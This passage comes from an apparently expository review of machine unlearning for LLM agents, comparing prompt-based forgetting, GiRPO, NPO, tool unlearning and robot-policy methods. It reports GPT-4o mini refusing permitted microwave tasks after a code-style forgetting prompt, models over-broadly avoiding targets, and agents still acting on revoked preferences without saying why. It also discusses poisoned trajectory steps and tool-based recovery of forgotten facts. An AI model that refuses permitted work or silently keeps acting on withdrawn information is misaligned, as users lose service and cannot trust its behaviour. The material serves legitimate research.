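This feedback is harder to clean than the records. Suppose the model wrote "look on the left side of the kitchen first" after a slow episode. The note may come from a visit to the forgotten cabinet, but a search for the cabinet's name would not find it. To handle such notes, Wang and colleagues record which memories each one came from. When the owner deletes a memory, their program also removes the notes that came only from that memory and keeps those with another source.

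In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about summaries, search indexes and user profiles. They add that an agent with tools can look up what its owner deleted, much as a household agent can relearn a place by going back to it.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion and instruction separately on agents that handle personal facts and tool-call results. Deleting the stored record had no effect within a running session. The agents still revealed or used the information in 86% to 100% of cases, because they had already worked it into their answers, summaries and plans. Telling the agents to forget worked better on ordinary tasks, but in every case at least one of six probing questions recovered the information.

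They also tested whether a withdrawn preference still affected an agent's choices. The user ruled out one of two similar providers, then revoked that preference, and the agent had to pick between them. An agent that had never known about the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time, while an agent told to forget the preference avoided the provider every time and never mentioned the reason.

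Deletion should work better for a household agent that carries nothing between episodes except the memory file. But Ye and colleagues didn't test deletion and the instruction separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

### Training a model to write the instructions

The instruction comes from what Ye and colleagues call a conversion model. This is a second, small language model (GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights) that turns the owner's request into a prompt for the agent. They train it in four steps:

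1. The conversion model writes three candidate prompts for the same request.
2. The researchers give each candidate to the agent and observe what it does.
3. They label a candidate "preferred" if the agent forgets the target and "dispreferred" if it doesn't, then pair every preferred candidate with every dispreferred one.
4. They train the conversion model on these pairs, so that it becomes more likely to write prompts of the kind that worked.

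The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a language model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a request x, a prompt y₊ that worked and a prompt y₋ that failed, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the conversion model writes a given prompt, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good prompt and halves that of the bad one, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 2 log 2, or about 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.22.

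Three candidates produce at most two pairs, and none if all three succeed or all three fail, so the conversion model learns nothing from the easiest and hardest requests. A single candidate can't produce a pair, yet Ye and colleagues tested that setting too. With one candidate per request, agents forgot 68% to 75% of the target cells in the treasure grid, compared with 98% or 99% with three. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of variety. But without pairs the conversion model can't be trained, and an untrained one reached 88% or 89% in another of their tests. It is unclear what they did differently in the single-candidate runs.

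The labels seem to depend only on whether the agent forgot its target. If so, a prompt that kept the agent away from every cabinet would count as a success even when the owner had asked about only one, and training would not steer the conversion model towards the narrower instruction.

### From request to prompt

When the owner in the earlier example asks how to keep the agent away from "cabinet 6", the conversion model outputs an instruction to remove "cabinet 6" from the prompt's list of receptacles, with the explanation that the agent will then no longer consider it.

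This is advice for whoever edits the prompt, but the method passes it to the agent's language model. The model must then behave as if the cabinet were missing from a list that it may still be able to read. An owner could instead use a few lines of code to delete the cabinet from each room description and from the list of admissible commands, and no instruction would have to mention it. That would work only for targets with a fixed name, because a route or a type of task has no single phrase to delete.

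Ye and colleagues compare their plain-English prompts with prompts that rewrite the instructions as Python code and prompts that give the agent worked examples of the desired behaviour without stating a rule.

### Results in the treasure grid

Plain English worked best in the grid. The table shows the range across three language models. A target counts as forgotten if the agent forgot it within five attempts.

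| Prompt style | Cells forgotten | Routes forgotten | Steps after forgetting a cell | Steps after forgetting a whole grid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain English | 98–99% | 98% | 22.1–22.5 | 57.4–60.8 |
| Python code | 89–90% | 90–93% | 21.7–22.1 | 58.4–59.4 |
| Worked examples | 76–82% | 81–83% | 20.9–21.3 | 48.6–51.6 |

The agents had needed about 20 steps before unlearning. With plain-English instructions, almost all the successes at forgetting cells and routes came on the first attempt. Worked examples produced the shortest routes when agents were meant to forget a cell, probably because the agents more often went straight through the forbidden cell.

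With plain-English instructions, agents' trips grew from about 25 steps when they had to forget five forbidden cells to about 29 when they had to forget ten, but they still forgot at least 97% of the targets. That share is surprisingly high compared with the results in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which tested 15 models with up to 12 simultaneous constraints on their output. The strongest model's success rate fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

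Forbidden cells may be easier because they are all of one kind, and the agent only has to check its next cell against a list. The same study found that as constraints accumulated, performance held up on simple yes-or-no decisions but fell on constraints that need sustained tracking. Forgetting a route requires such tracking because the agent must remember where it has already been. The grid tests covered at most three routes.

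### Results in ALFWorld

With plain-English prompts in ALFWorld, all three models forgot every target within five attempts. They differed in how often the first attempt worked and in how many tasks they could complete.

| Forget target | GPT-4o mini: first attempt | GPT-4o mini: success before → after | Claude 3 Haiku: first attempt | Claude 3 Haiku: success before → after | Llama 3.3: first attempt | Llama 3.3: success before → after |
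|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One object | 98% | 95% → 93% | 85% | 83% → 82% | 93% | 94% → 93% |
| A route | 100% | 91% → 88% | 85% | 75% → 72% | 97% | 90% → 87% |
| A task type | 100% | 85% → 83% | 100% | 71% → 68% | 100% | 94% → 93% |
| A kind of room | 100% | 94% → 93% | 100% | 86% → 81% | 100% | 92% → 90% |

Most of these losses are too small to be reliable individually. Prompts written as code caused larger losses. For example, Claude's success rate fell from 85% to 67% after one such prompt made it forget a kind of room.

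Agents given worked examples completed only 7% to 42% of the tasks even before anyone tried to make them forget. Their forgetting scores mean little, because an agent that completes few tasks will rarely open the forbidden cabinet anyway.

The models are also old. OpenAI announced the first in July 2024, in *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), and the other two came out the same year. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, less than three weeks after the date on *Secure Forgetting*. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat that third of the experiment through Anthropic's own service. A newer model might avoid some of the mistakes described next, but these results can't show whether it would.

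### Hot mugs and microwaves

When the target was "heating tasks", the models sometimes classified tasks differently from the researchers. In one episode, Claude carried out a task to put a "hot" mug in a cabinet. The mug had to be heated first, so Claude should not have done the task.

Ye and colleagues use this episode to explain why Claude's first attempts failed more often than those of the other models. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's low first-attempt scores were for objects and routes. With plain-English prompts, Claude forgot task types on the first attempt every time.

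GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake when given instructions as code. It reasoned that putting something in a microwave always involves heating, so it refused tasks that only required placing an object inside. Its success rate on the tasks it should still have performed fell from 88% to 71%.

Neither mistake could happen with a grid cell, because a cell has coordinates and the agent is either in it or not. A task type described in words has no such clear boundary. ALFWorld records the type of every task, so a program that read this label could block the heating tasks without interpreting the word "hot".

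### Two targets at once

The unclear boundaries lowered the success rate more when the owner asked for two targets at once. This table shows how many percentage points the rate fell with plain-English prompts.

| Forget target | GPT-4o mini: one / two | Claude 3 Haiku: one / two | Llama 3.3: one / two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects | 2 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| Routes | 3 / 3 | 3 / gain of 6 | 3 / 3 |
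| Task types | 2 / 15 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| Kinds of room | 1 / 9 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 13 |

Adding a second object or route lowered performance only slightly, but adding a second task type lowered GPT-4o mini's by 15 points, and adding a second kind of room lowered Llama's by 13. Ye and colleagues conclude that these models interpreted the instructions too broadly. The furniture lists may have made this worse for rooms. If an agent must avoid any room with a bed and some drawers or with a desk and a lamp, many rooms will fit one description or the other.

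Claude lost much less. Ye and colleagues suggest that it followed the forgetting instructions less aggressively, and so was less likely to lose useful knowledge along with what it was told to forget.

Code prompts lowered performance more, and they did so for objects too. Llama's success rate fell from 88% to 60% when it had to avoid two objects, and to 55% when it had to avoid two kinds of room.

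### What the conversion model adds

To test whether the conversion model was necessary, Ye and colleagues first used it without training, then removed it and gave the owner's request directly to the agent. The table covers a single cell or object.

| Source of the prompt | Grid: within five attempts | Grid: first attempt | ALFWorld: within five attempts | ALFWorld: first attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
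| Trained conversion model | 97–99% | 92–96% | 97–100% | 92–95% |
| Untrained conversion model | 88–89% | 77–82% | 87–90% | 73–75% |
| The owner's request | 75–78% | 63–68% | 71–84% | 68–74% |

Training clearly helped, and so did a larger base model. A version built on the smaller GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights) reached only 81% in the grid and 84% in ALFWorld.

The bottom row is a weak baseline, however. In the cabinet example, the request is a question about how to modify the agent's prompt, so an agent that receives it as a prompt has to work out that it should also obey the answer. It managed this surprisingly often. A more informative comparison would be a plain sentence such as "Never use cabinet 6", which any owner could write without a conversion model.

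The scores also vary between experiments. With the same method, Claude forgot an object at the first attempt 85% of the time in the main test and 95% of the time in the comparisons above. In ALFWorld, training raised first-attempt success by 17 to 22 points, which is more than this 10-point difference.

### A prompt that reveals its target

A prompt meant to make an agent forget a whole environment can reveal what the agent is supposed to forget. For example, the ALFWorld instruction described earlier has the agent recognise a forgotten bedroom by its furniture and skip its task there, which was to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp.

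Anyone who reads this prompt learns what is in the room and what the agent used to do there. In the drone scenario, Ye and colleagues warn that an adversary who gains access to the prompt history could reconstruct a restricted site from it. Their method deletes the site from the drone's memory, but could then put a description of it back into the prompts.

The problem predates agents. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) includes a simple baseline for making a language model "forget" a set of authors. The prompt contains all their names, a statement that the model knows nothing about them, and an instruction to answer any question about them incorrectly. This was harmless because the authors were fictional, but with real people the prompt would list everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

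An owner could avoid the disclosure by moving the check out of the prompt. A separate program could store a one-way fingerprint of the room's description, which is hard to turn back into the text, and withhold the task whenever a new description produced the same fingerprint. The language model would then never read a list of the room's contents as something to avoid. But this would only control which tasks reach the agent, and would not change what the model had learned.

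The example prompt also makes the agent skip the task. This conflicts with the stated aim that the agent act as if it were seeing the environment for the first time, because an agent new to the environment would look for the alarm clock.

### The theoretical guarantee

Ye and colleagues offer a proof that an agent unlearned in this way becomes indistinguishable from a reference agent. Their bound is

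KL(P_un ‖ P_ref) ≤ L × E[KL(π ‖ π*)] ≤ Lε.

P_un and P_ref describe the behaviour of the unlearned agent and the reference agent, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The trained conversion model is π, and an ideal one is π*. L measures how strongly the agent's behaviour can respond to a change in the conversion model's output. As training improves the conversion model, ε approaches zero, so the difference between the two agents should disappear.

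Ye and colleagues' proof assumes that the ideal conversion model's prompts already make the agent behave almost exactly like the reference agent. The theorem then shows only that a nearly ideal conversion model gives nearly the same result. It doesn't show that a prompt can make an agent behave as if it had never learned something, which is the point in dispute.

In the 3×3 grid discussed earlier, the reference agent sometimes enters the forgotten corner, but the training procedure labels a prompt as successful if the agent stays out. The ideal prompt by that measure is a complete ban on entering the corner. Better training would make the ban more reliable without making the agent behave more like the reference agent.

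The proof that training converges assumes that the logarithms of the conversion model's probabilities are a linear function of its weights, which isn't true of a neural network. It also requires the training pairs to differ in as many independent directions as there are weights. With 2.7 billion weights and two pairs per request, that would take more than a billion requests.

These objections concern the guarantee and leave the measured results standing. An instruction can work well without a theorem to explain it.

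### Instructions against recorded routes

Shi and Wang tried the same approach on their own agent, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained by reinforcement learning on household tasks. They had no code from the original study, so they wrote their own version. For each task, they put the recorded sequence of commands into a fixed instruction not to repeat it, and sent the agent that instruction at every step. They don't mention training a conversion model.

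The instruction had very little effect. Exact match on the cleaning tasks fell from 33.9% to 29.4%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that the test scored one run per task. If so, 220 of the 650 cleaning runs matched the recording before the instruction and 191 afterwards. Assuming the two sets of runs are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is about five points, slightly more than the fall itself, so the fall could be due to chance. Across all 3,553 tasks, Shi and Wang's figures for each task type combine to give a fall from 22.8% to 21.4%, which could also be due to chance. By comparison, further training with no signal to forget had reduced exact match on the cleaning tasks by more than ten points.

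A list of successful commands may even help an agent that ignores the instruction not to use them. The success rate rose from 74.4% to 80.5% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, and from 91.1% to 93.7% on heating tasks. These gains could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if the agent sometimes used the forbidden commands as a hint.

An owner who wants many routes forgotten would need one prompt to cover them all. Shi and Wang could not fit thousands of trajectories into one prompt, so they divided them into groups of 50 and tested each group separately.

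| | Exact match before | Exact match after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean and place | 33.9% | 16.2% | 91.5% | 81.2% |
| Heat and place | 26.6% | 6.5% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| Cool and place | 19.7% | 2.8% | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Pick and place | 32.8% | 18.5% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| Pick two and place | 10.7% | 3.0% | 83.9% | 71.8% |
| Examine in light | 5.5% | 2.0% | 74.4% | 64.9% |
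| All tasks | 22.8% | 9.2% | 88.1% | 76.6% |

By Shi and Wang's own measure, the agent forgot far more with 50 routes in the prompt than with one, although they describe the result as a further decline in the method's effectiveness. The agent did get worse at completing the tasks, but these failures explain only part of the drop in exact match. If the newly failed tasks had been as likely to match the recording as the other successful ones, they would account for about 3 points of the 13.6-point drop.

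The rest may simply be the result of the prompt disrupting the agent. A prompt with 50 lists of commands is a large change for a small model trained on a fixed format, and almost any disturbance lowers exact match. A useful control would be a prompt of the same length with 50 routes from unrelated tasks. If that lowered exact match as much, the agent would not be responding to the particular routes it was told to forget.

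Shi and Wang also found that a competing instruction weakened the effect of the forgetting prompt.

### Why the two studies disagree

The approach appears nearly perfect in *Secure Forgetting* and nearly useless in Shi and Wang's study, and differences between the agents could explain much of this. In *Secure Forgetting*, the owner can delete what the agent learned from practice. Shi and Wang's agent had its routes stored in its weights, so the instruction had to work against a trained habit.

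*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured this kind of conflict with single words, in a larger model of the same Qwen2.5 family. The model had to answer questions such as the capital of France without using the obvious word. It broke this ban in 5% of samples when its probability of giving the word without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. In 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, naming the word had made the model more likely to use it. If commands behave like words, which Rana did not test, the routes an agent favours most would also be the hardest to forbid.

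The scoring also differs, since Ye and colleagues require only one success in five attempts. Shi and Wang's agent strayed from the recorded cleaning route in about two-thirds of its runs before it received any instruction, so it would usually have passed that test without forgetting anything. A perfect score for routes in ALFWorld is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent repeated them beforehand.

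Shi and Wang point out that the original method was built for a different purpose. Its household example for routes is a general rule, to search the farthest places first, whereas they asked their agent to avoid one exact list of commands in one particular task. Unlike the rule, the list didn't tell the agent what to do instead. This is only a partial defence of the method, because the formal definition in *Secure Forgetting* also covers individual trajectories, and its agents did avoid specific routes in the grid. Using a fixed template instead of the trained conversion model may also have put the method at a disadvantage. In the original tests, prompts from the trained model made agents forget an object at the first attempt about 20 points more often than prompts from an untrained one.

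## Can changing the weights remove a learned course of action?

An instruction leaves an agent's habits in place, and the agent has to resist them. An owner who can retrain the model can try to change the habits themselves. Shi and Wang tried this on their ALFWorld agent. The methods they borrowed from work on forgetting facts left the agent either unable to do its cleaning tasks or still repeating many of the recorded runs. Their own method, GiRPO, stopped nearly all exact repeats of those runs but lowered the agent's success rate by about three points.

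It is less clear how much of the underlying behaviour disappeared. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) caution that changing a model's parameters doesn't by itself prove removal.

### Methods built to erase facts

Ordinary training raises the probability of a desired response by reducing its cross-entropy (CE), which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Gradient ascent does the reverse for responses the model should forget. The loss that Shi and Wang use is

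L = −CE(forget set) + β × CE(retain set),

with β set to 10 so that the retained tasks carry more weight. The forget term has no natural stopping point. Cutting a response's probability from 50% to 5% raises its cross-entropy from 0.7 to 3.0, and cutting it to 0.5% raises it to 5.3. Training therefore keeps pushing long after the agent has stopped giving the response.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the training signal against a response as that response becomes less likely. In its simplest form, the forget term is log(1 + π/π₀), where π is the response's current probability and π₀ its probability before unlearning. The term starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.095 once the response is a tenth as likely as before and to 0.01 at a hundredth, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the term.

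Both methods take prompts paired with responses, so Shi and Wang cut each recorded run into one pair per step. In the second pair from the alarm-clock run, the prompt contains the task, the first command and the list of objects on the dresser. The response is the agent's reasoning followed by "take alarmclock 1 from dresser 1". Training on this pair makes the agent less likely to pick up an alarm clock in front of it when its task is to fetch one, even though every successful run must include that step.

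The table shows the results for the 650 cleaning tasks, with the same Qwen2.5 agent as in the prompt tests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the agent to prefer a response from a substitute run over the recorded response. The control agent practised only the retained tasks.

| Method | Success on cleaning tasks | Exact match | Judged similarity | Success on retained tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
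| Before unlearning | 91.5% | 33.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 85.6% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 19.9% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| Control | 92.2% | 23.4% | 83.0% | 90.6% |
| NPO plus the control's practice | 82.5% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| NPO with substitute cleaning runs | 87.9% | 12.0% | Not reported | 79.5% |
| GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

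Gradient ascent and NPO almost eliminated exact repeats, but only because the agent could no longer clean anything. Gradient ascent also damaged other skills. Success on heating tasks fell from 91.1% to 73.2%, and to 6.8% with β set to 1. DPO did much less harm, but its rate of exact repeats was only 3.5 points below the control's.

### Whether splitting the run is to blame

Shi and Wang blame the poor results partly on the splitting, which they say ignores how each step depends on the others. But each prompt already contains the earlier steps. With c for a command and h for the history before it, the probability that the agent issues a whole sequence is

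P(c₁ | h₁) × P(c₂ | h₂) × P(c₃ | h₃) × …

The logarithm of this product is the sum of the logarithms for each pair, so lowering that sum is the same as lowering the logarithm for the whole run. GiRPO's loss also has one term per step.

A lack of practice explains the collapse better. NPO's retain set contained no cleaning tasks, so nothing in the training supported the steps that cleaning requires. In a fairer variant, Shi and Wang replaced the retain set with substitute runs of the cleaning tasks, still cut into pairs, and success on cleaning recovered from 1.2% to 87.9%. The agent then had no practice on the other tasks, and its success on cooling fell from 83.7% to 63.6%. Reward-based practice on the retained tasks alone also restored success on cleaning, to 82.5%.

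NPO with practice on both groups of tasks would be the closest match to GiRPO, but Shi and Wang don't report that combination. GiRPO beat the versions of NPO they tried, but this doesn't show that the advantage comes from treating the run as a whole.

Another objection to gradient ascent, from Wang and colleagues, is that it makes a model confidently wrong and moves its weights a long way. They instead train the model to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network on the material to be forgotten, so that it becomes uncertain. This may work for forgetting a medical fact, but an agent that is uncertain about every command would wander, and the agent here still has to wash the knife.

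### How GiRPO works

GiRPO stands for group-injected relative policy optimisation. It extends group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts with one another. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the central formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

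Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes the commands in an attempt more likely if its advantage A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If four attempts earn 10, 10, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn 10, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

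Training can only discourage what the agent happens to do, which is a problem for forgetting. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO to remove facts from a language model, with a reward of 1 for an answer that avoids every forbidden term and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) points out that such a reward does not reflect how close a failed answer came. If every sampled answer contains a forbidden term, the rewards are all zero and so are the advantages.

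GiRPO avoids the problem by placing the unwanted run in the group. For each target task, training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task several times, and the program discards any attempt identical to the forget trajectory.
2. The program adds the recorded forget trajectory to the group, as if the agent had just produced it.
3. It gives that trajectory a reward slightly below the lowest real one: r_f = min(r) − δ.
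4. It calculates μ and σ from the real attempts only, so their advantages are the same as in ordinary GRPO.
5. It limits the penalty on the forget trajectory to a maximum of λ: A_f = max((r_f − μ)/σ, −λ).
6. It updates the agent on the whole group. A further term in the loss discourages changes in behaviour on the retained tasks.

Shi and Wang illustrate the fourth and fifth steps with four real attempts that each earn a reward of 10. With δ = 0.1, the forget trajectory gets 9.9. If the program pooled all five rewards, the mean would be 9.98 and the standard deviation 0.04. Each real attempt would have an advantage of 0.02/0.04 = +0.5, and the forget trajectory would have an advantage of −0.08/0.04 = −2.0.

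With separate statistics, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is zero. The real attempts have an advantage of zero, as they would if nothing had been added to the group. For the forget trajectory, the formula divides −0.1 by zero (in practice by a tiny constant), which gives a very large penalty. The limit λ, also 0.1 in this example, reduces the penalty to −0.1.

| Calculation | Each real attempt | Forget trajectory |
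|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary GRPO, nothing added | 0 | – |
| Pooled rewards | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Separate statistics, no limit | 0 | Extremely negative |
| Separate statistics, λ = 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

Shi and Wang call the +0.5 spurious because it rewards all four attempts without any evidence that one is better than another. They prove that when G real attempts earn the same reward, pooling gives each an advantage of 1/√G and the forget trajectory −√G, whatever the value of δ. With 16 attempts, these are +0.25 and −4. The bonus might still help, since making the alternatives more likely is part of the aim. Shi and Wang don't report training an agent with pooled rewards, so they show that a bias exists but not how much harm it does.

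The limit may also matter less in practice than in the example. Removing it changed the results little for values of δ up to 10, and success dropped sharply only when δ was 100.

### What the training rewards

GiRPO penalises every step of the forget trajectory equally. In the alarm-clock run, the agent needs the last three steps, so the easiest way to avoid the forbidden sequence is to change the beginning, which it did by opening an empty drawer first.

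The program makes this more likely because it discards only exact copies. An attempt with one extra command stays in the group and earns the full 10 points. If the recorded run contained a poisoned microwave step, an attempt that opened a drawer and then started the microwave would also earn 10 points. Its advantage would be positive whenever some other attempts failed, and training would then reinforce the microwave step.

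The added trajectory has the opposite effect, making the microwave step less likely in that situation and probably in similar ones. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, because the forget trajectories in these tests were ordinary runs of the agent, with no poisoned steps. An owner could avoid the conflict by discarding or penalising every attempt that contains the harmful step, but would have to know which step is harmful, whereas GiRPO needs only the recorded run.

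### Results by task type

The next table compares the original agent with the control and GiRPO. In the mixed setting, the 100 target tasks come from all six task types.

| Forget set | Exact match: original / control / GiRPO | Similarity: original / control / GiRPO | Success on targets: original → GiRPO | Success on retained tasks: original → GiRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleaning | 33.9% / 23.4% / 1.4% | 83.0% / 83.0% / 60.5% | 91.5% → 88.4% | 87.3% → 88.5% |
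| Heating | 26.6% / 13.5% / 3.7% | 79.2% / 75.7% / 60.3% | 91.1% → 87.6% | 87.6% → 87.1% |
| Cooling | 19.7% / 13.1% / 3.6% | 76.4% / 71.1% / 61.7% | 83.7% → 86.5% | 88.8% → 88.8% |
| Mixed | 19.0% / 12.0% / 6.7% | 75.4% / 71.4% / 70.4% | 82.0% → 87.0% | 88.2% → 88.6% |

GiRPO's effect is clearest on the cleaning tasks, where exact match and similarity were both about 22 points below the control. Success on the retained tasks hardly changed in any setting. The gains on the cooling and mixed targets probably come from extra practice rather than forgetting, because the control improved there too, by 4.9 and 3.3 points.

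In the mixed setting, GiRPO's exact match was about 5 points below the control's, and its similarity was only 1 point below. NPO reduced exact match further, to 3.8%, and similarity to 64.0%, but it also reduced success by about 7 points on the targets and 11 on the retained tasks.

The mixed setting is probably harder because training keeps reinforcing almost the same behaviour. A random draw of 100 tasks includes about 18 of the 650 cleaning tasks, so the agent must drop its usual way of cleaning in those 18 while training rewards that method in the other 630 or so. Many real requests would resemble the mixed setting, since someone who wants one recorded run removed usually won't want every run of that type removed. The cleaning result is therefore a better guide to what GiRPO can do under favourable conditions than to how it would handle a single request.

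### Runs that had succeeded and runs that had failed

The agent had completed its task in 595 of the 650 recorded cleaning runs and failed in the other 55. After unlearning, it attempted each of the 55 failed tasks five more times and never repeated the failed run. On the other 595 tasks, an average of nine attempts per round still repeated the recorded run exactly. Shi and Wang conclude that successful runs are harder to forget because the agent has learned them well. But they don't say how often the agent repeated its failed runs before unlearning, and it may rarely have done so.

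The agent succeeded on 553 of the 595 tasks (92.94%) and 22 of the other 55 (40%). In total, it succeeded on 575 of 650 (88.5%), which matches the overall 88.4% apart from rounding.

Shi and Wang describe these results as a fall from 100% and a rise from 0%, but the groups start at those figures because the tasks were sorted by whether the recorded run had succeeded. If all the tasks were equally hard and the original agent tried them again, it would succeed on about 91.5% of each group, so the first group would appear to get worse and the second to get better without any unlearning. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the effect would be smaller, but it must account for some of the reported loss and gain. The overall drop of 3.1 points is a fairer measure of how much unlearning reduced the agent's performance.

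### What a similarity of 60% leaves in place

The agents that could no longer clean scored about 13% for similarity to the recorded runs, and the agent trained with GiRPO scored 60.5%. Much of the difference must come from steps that all successful cleaning runs share. The rest could come from a surviving habit, such as searching the same places in the same order. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could train a reference agent without the recorded runs and measure how similar its runs are to them. If that agent also scored about 60%, the GiRPO agent's score would not be evidence of a surviving habit.

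Similarity is also a poor guide to whether one bad step remains. An agent that dropped the microwave step from a ten-command run and changed nothing else would still score high, while one that kept the step but searched different cupboards could score lower. For a poisoned run, the owner should count how often the agent starts the microwave when the task doesn't call for it.

Exact match and similarity diverged further in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for and buys a product that fits a description. Shi and Wang tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget its runs on 100 of 1,000 tasks. GiRPO reduced exact match from 19.4% to 3.9% but similarity only from 86.5% to 79.5%. The agent writes its own search terms, so changing one word breaks an exact match. With GiRPO, success on the target tasks rose from 68.1% to 76.2%. NPO reduced exact match only to 16.9%, and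 success fell to 58.7%.

### Forgetting how to use a tool

Some owners want the agent to fail at the target task. In *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng and Amiri (2025) consider a hospital's language model that has learned to call a program that handles patient data and later turns out to be insecure. The model should lose the ability to call that program but still be able to use its other tools. By this standard, unlearning would count as a success if the agent could no longer clean.

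Their method, ToolDelete, works best with a copy of the model from before it learned any tools, but another model that doesn't know the tools can be used instead. They give this tool-free model requests that involve the unwanted tools and record its answers. They then train the current model to give similar answers while still using the other tools as before. Finally, they adjust the weights in a direction meant to preserve general abilities such as reasoning and following instructions.

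The table shows results after removing 20% of the 495 tools in the ToolAlpaca dataset. The scores measure how well the model solves tasks that depend on the tools.

| Method | Removed tools | Kept tools | General abilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 75.7 | 73.1 | 24.1 |
| Retraining without the tools | 38.5 | 71.8 | 21.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 51.4 | 14.5 |
| NPO | 30.1 | 66.9 | 19.2 |
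| ToolDelete (DPO version) | 28.7 | 75.1 | 23.1 |

A model that never trained on the removed tools still scored 38.5 on them, presumably because it could work out how to use some of them from its general knowledge. Similarly, in the grid worlds, an agent coped well in a grid it had never visited. A model treated with ToolDelete scored about ten points lower. The lower score is an advantage if the tools are dangerous, but it also means the model doesn't behave like one that never learned them.

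Tool unlearning is too broad for the poisoned alarm-clock run, because the agent still needs the microwave for other tasks. An intermediate target is the use of permitted tools for a forbidden purpose. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with NPO to forget facts about famous people. Its score on those facts, based on overlap with the correct answers, fell from 57.7 to 44.6, but rose to 68.6 when the model had access to search tools.

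They then added a round of GRPO in which a language model judged each run as a whole. The model being trained received +1 for safely declining to answer, −0.5 for looking for the forbidden information without finding it, and −2 for stating it in the answer. It also received −1 for needlessly refusing a question about another subject, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. Afterwards, the model with tools scored 47.5 on the forbidden facts and used tools less often when asked about them. Its score on related facts that it was meant to keep fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

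This training discourages a kind of conduct in a given context, however the model phrases its search, so adding one irrelevant step doesn't evade it. But it needs a judge that can recognise the conduct, and it can penalise only what the model tries during training. By contrast, GiRPO can act on a recorded run even if the agent never repeats it.

### Habits in robots' weights

Ranjan and Polyzou found similar side effects in a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They used recordings from real robots to compare methods for removing unwanted behaviours from the policy. After gradient ascent, it completed 40% of its tasks, and unsafe or disallowed behaviour occurred in 5% of tests. These figures were 74% and 8% after NPO, and 78% and 5% after their own method, VLA-Forget.

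VLA-Forget changes selected layers in three parts of the policy: the part that processes images, the part that links images to language, and the part that chooses movements. Changing only the image-processing part left unsafe behaviour in 12% of tests, so a learned behaviour can apparently remain in one part after training has weakened it in another.

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) target a mistake that recurs across many runs. A robot arm closes its gripper on empty air, moves to the destination and opens the gripper there, as if it were carrying the object. There is no single recorded run to remove, and each movement is useful on its own.

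The team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the policy's internal activity as a small number of active "features" at any moment. They looked for features that are stronger in runs with this mistake than in other runs:

score = average in failures with the mistake − ½ × (average in clean successes + average in other failures).

They narrowed the candidates further to the best five, then adjusted the policy's weights to weaken those five and strengthen five features associated with success. The table shows the results in two simulators, the second of which simulates kitchens.

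| | LIBERO-Plus: runs with the mistake | LIBERO-Plus: success | RoboCasa: runs with the mistake | RoboCasa: success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before unlearning | 70.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 41.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 4.8% |
| Feature-based unlearning | 44.0% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 54.3% |

Gradient ascent made the mistake more common. It penalised every movement in the failed runs, including the sensible ones, without training the policy to do anything else. The feature-based method reduced the mistake by more than a third in both simulators and preserved about 89% of what had previously gone right, though the mistake still occurred in 44% of runs in one simulator and 23% in the other. This method is better suited than GiRPO to a habit that appears in many different runs, because it doesn't depend on any one sequence of actions, but it needs enough labelled examples of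 the mistake to find the right features.

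## Is the behaviour gone or only hidden?

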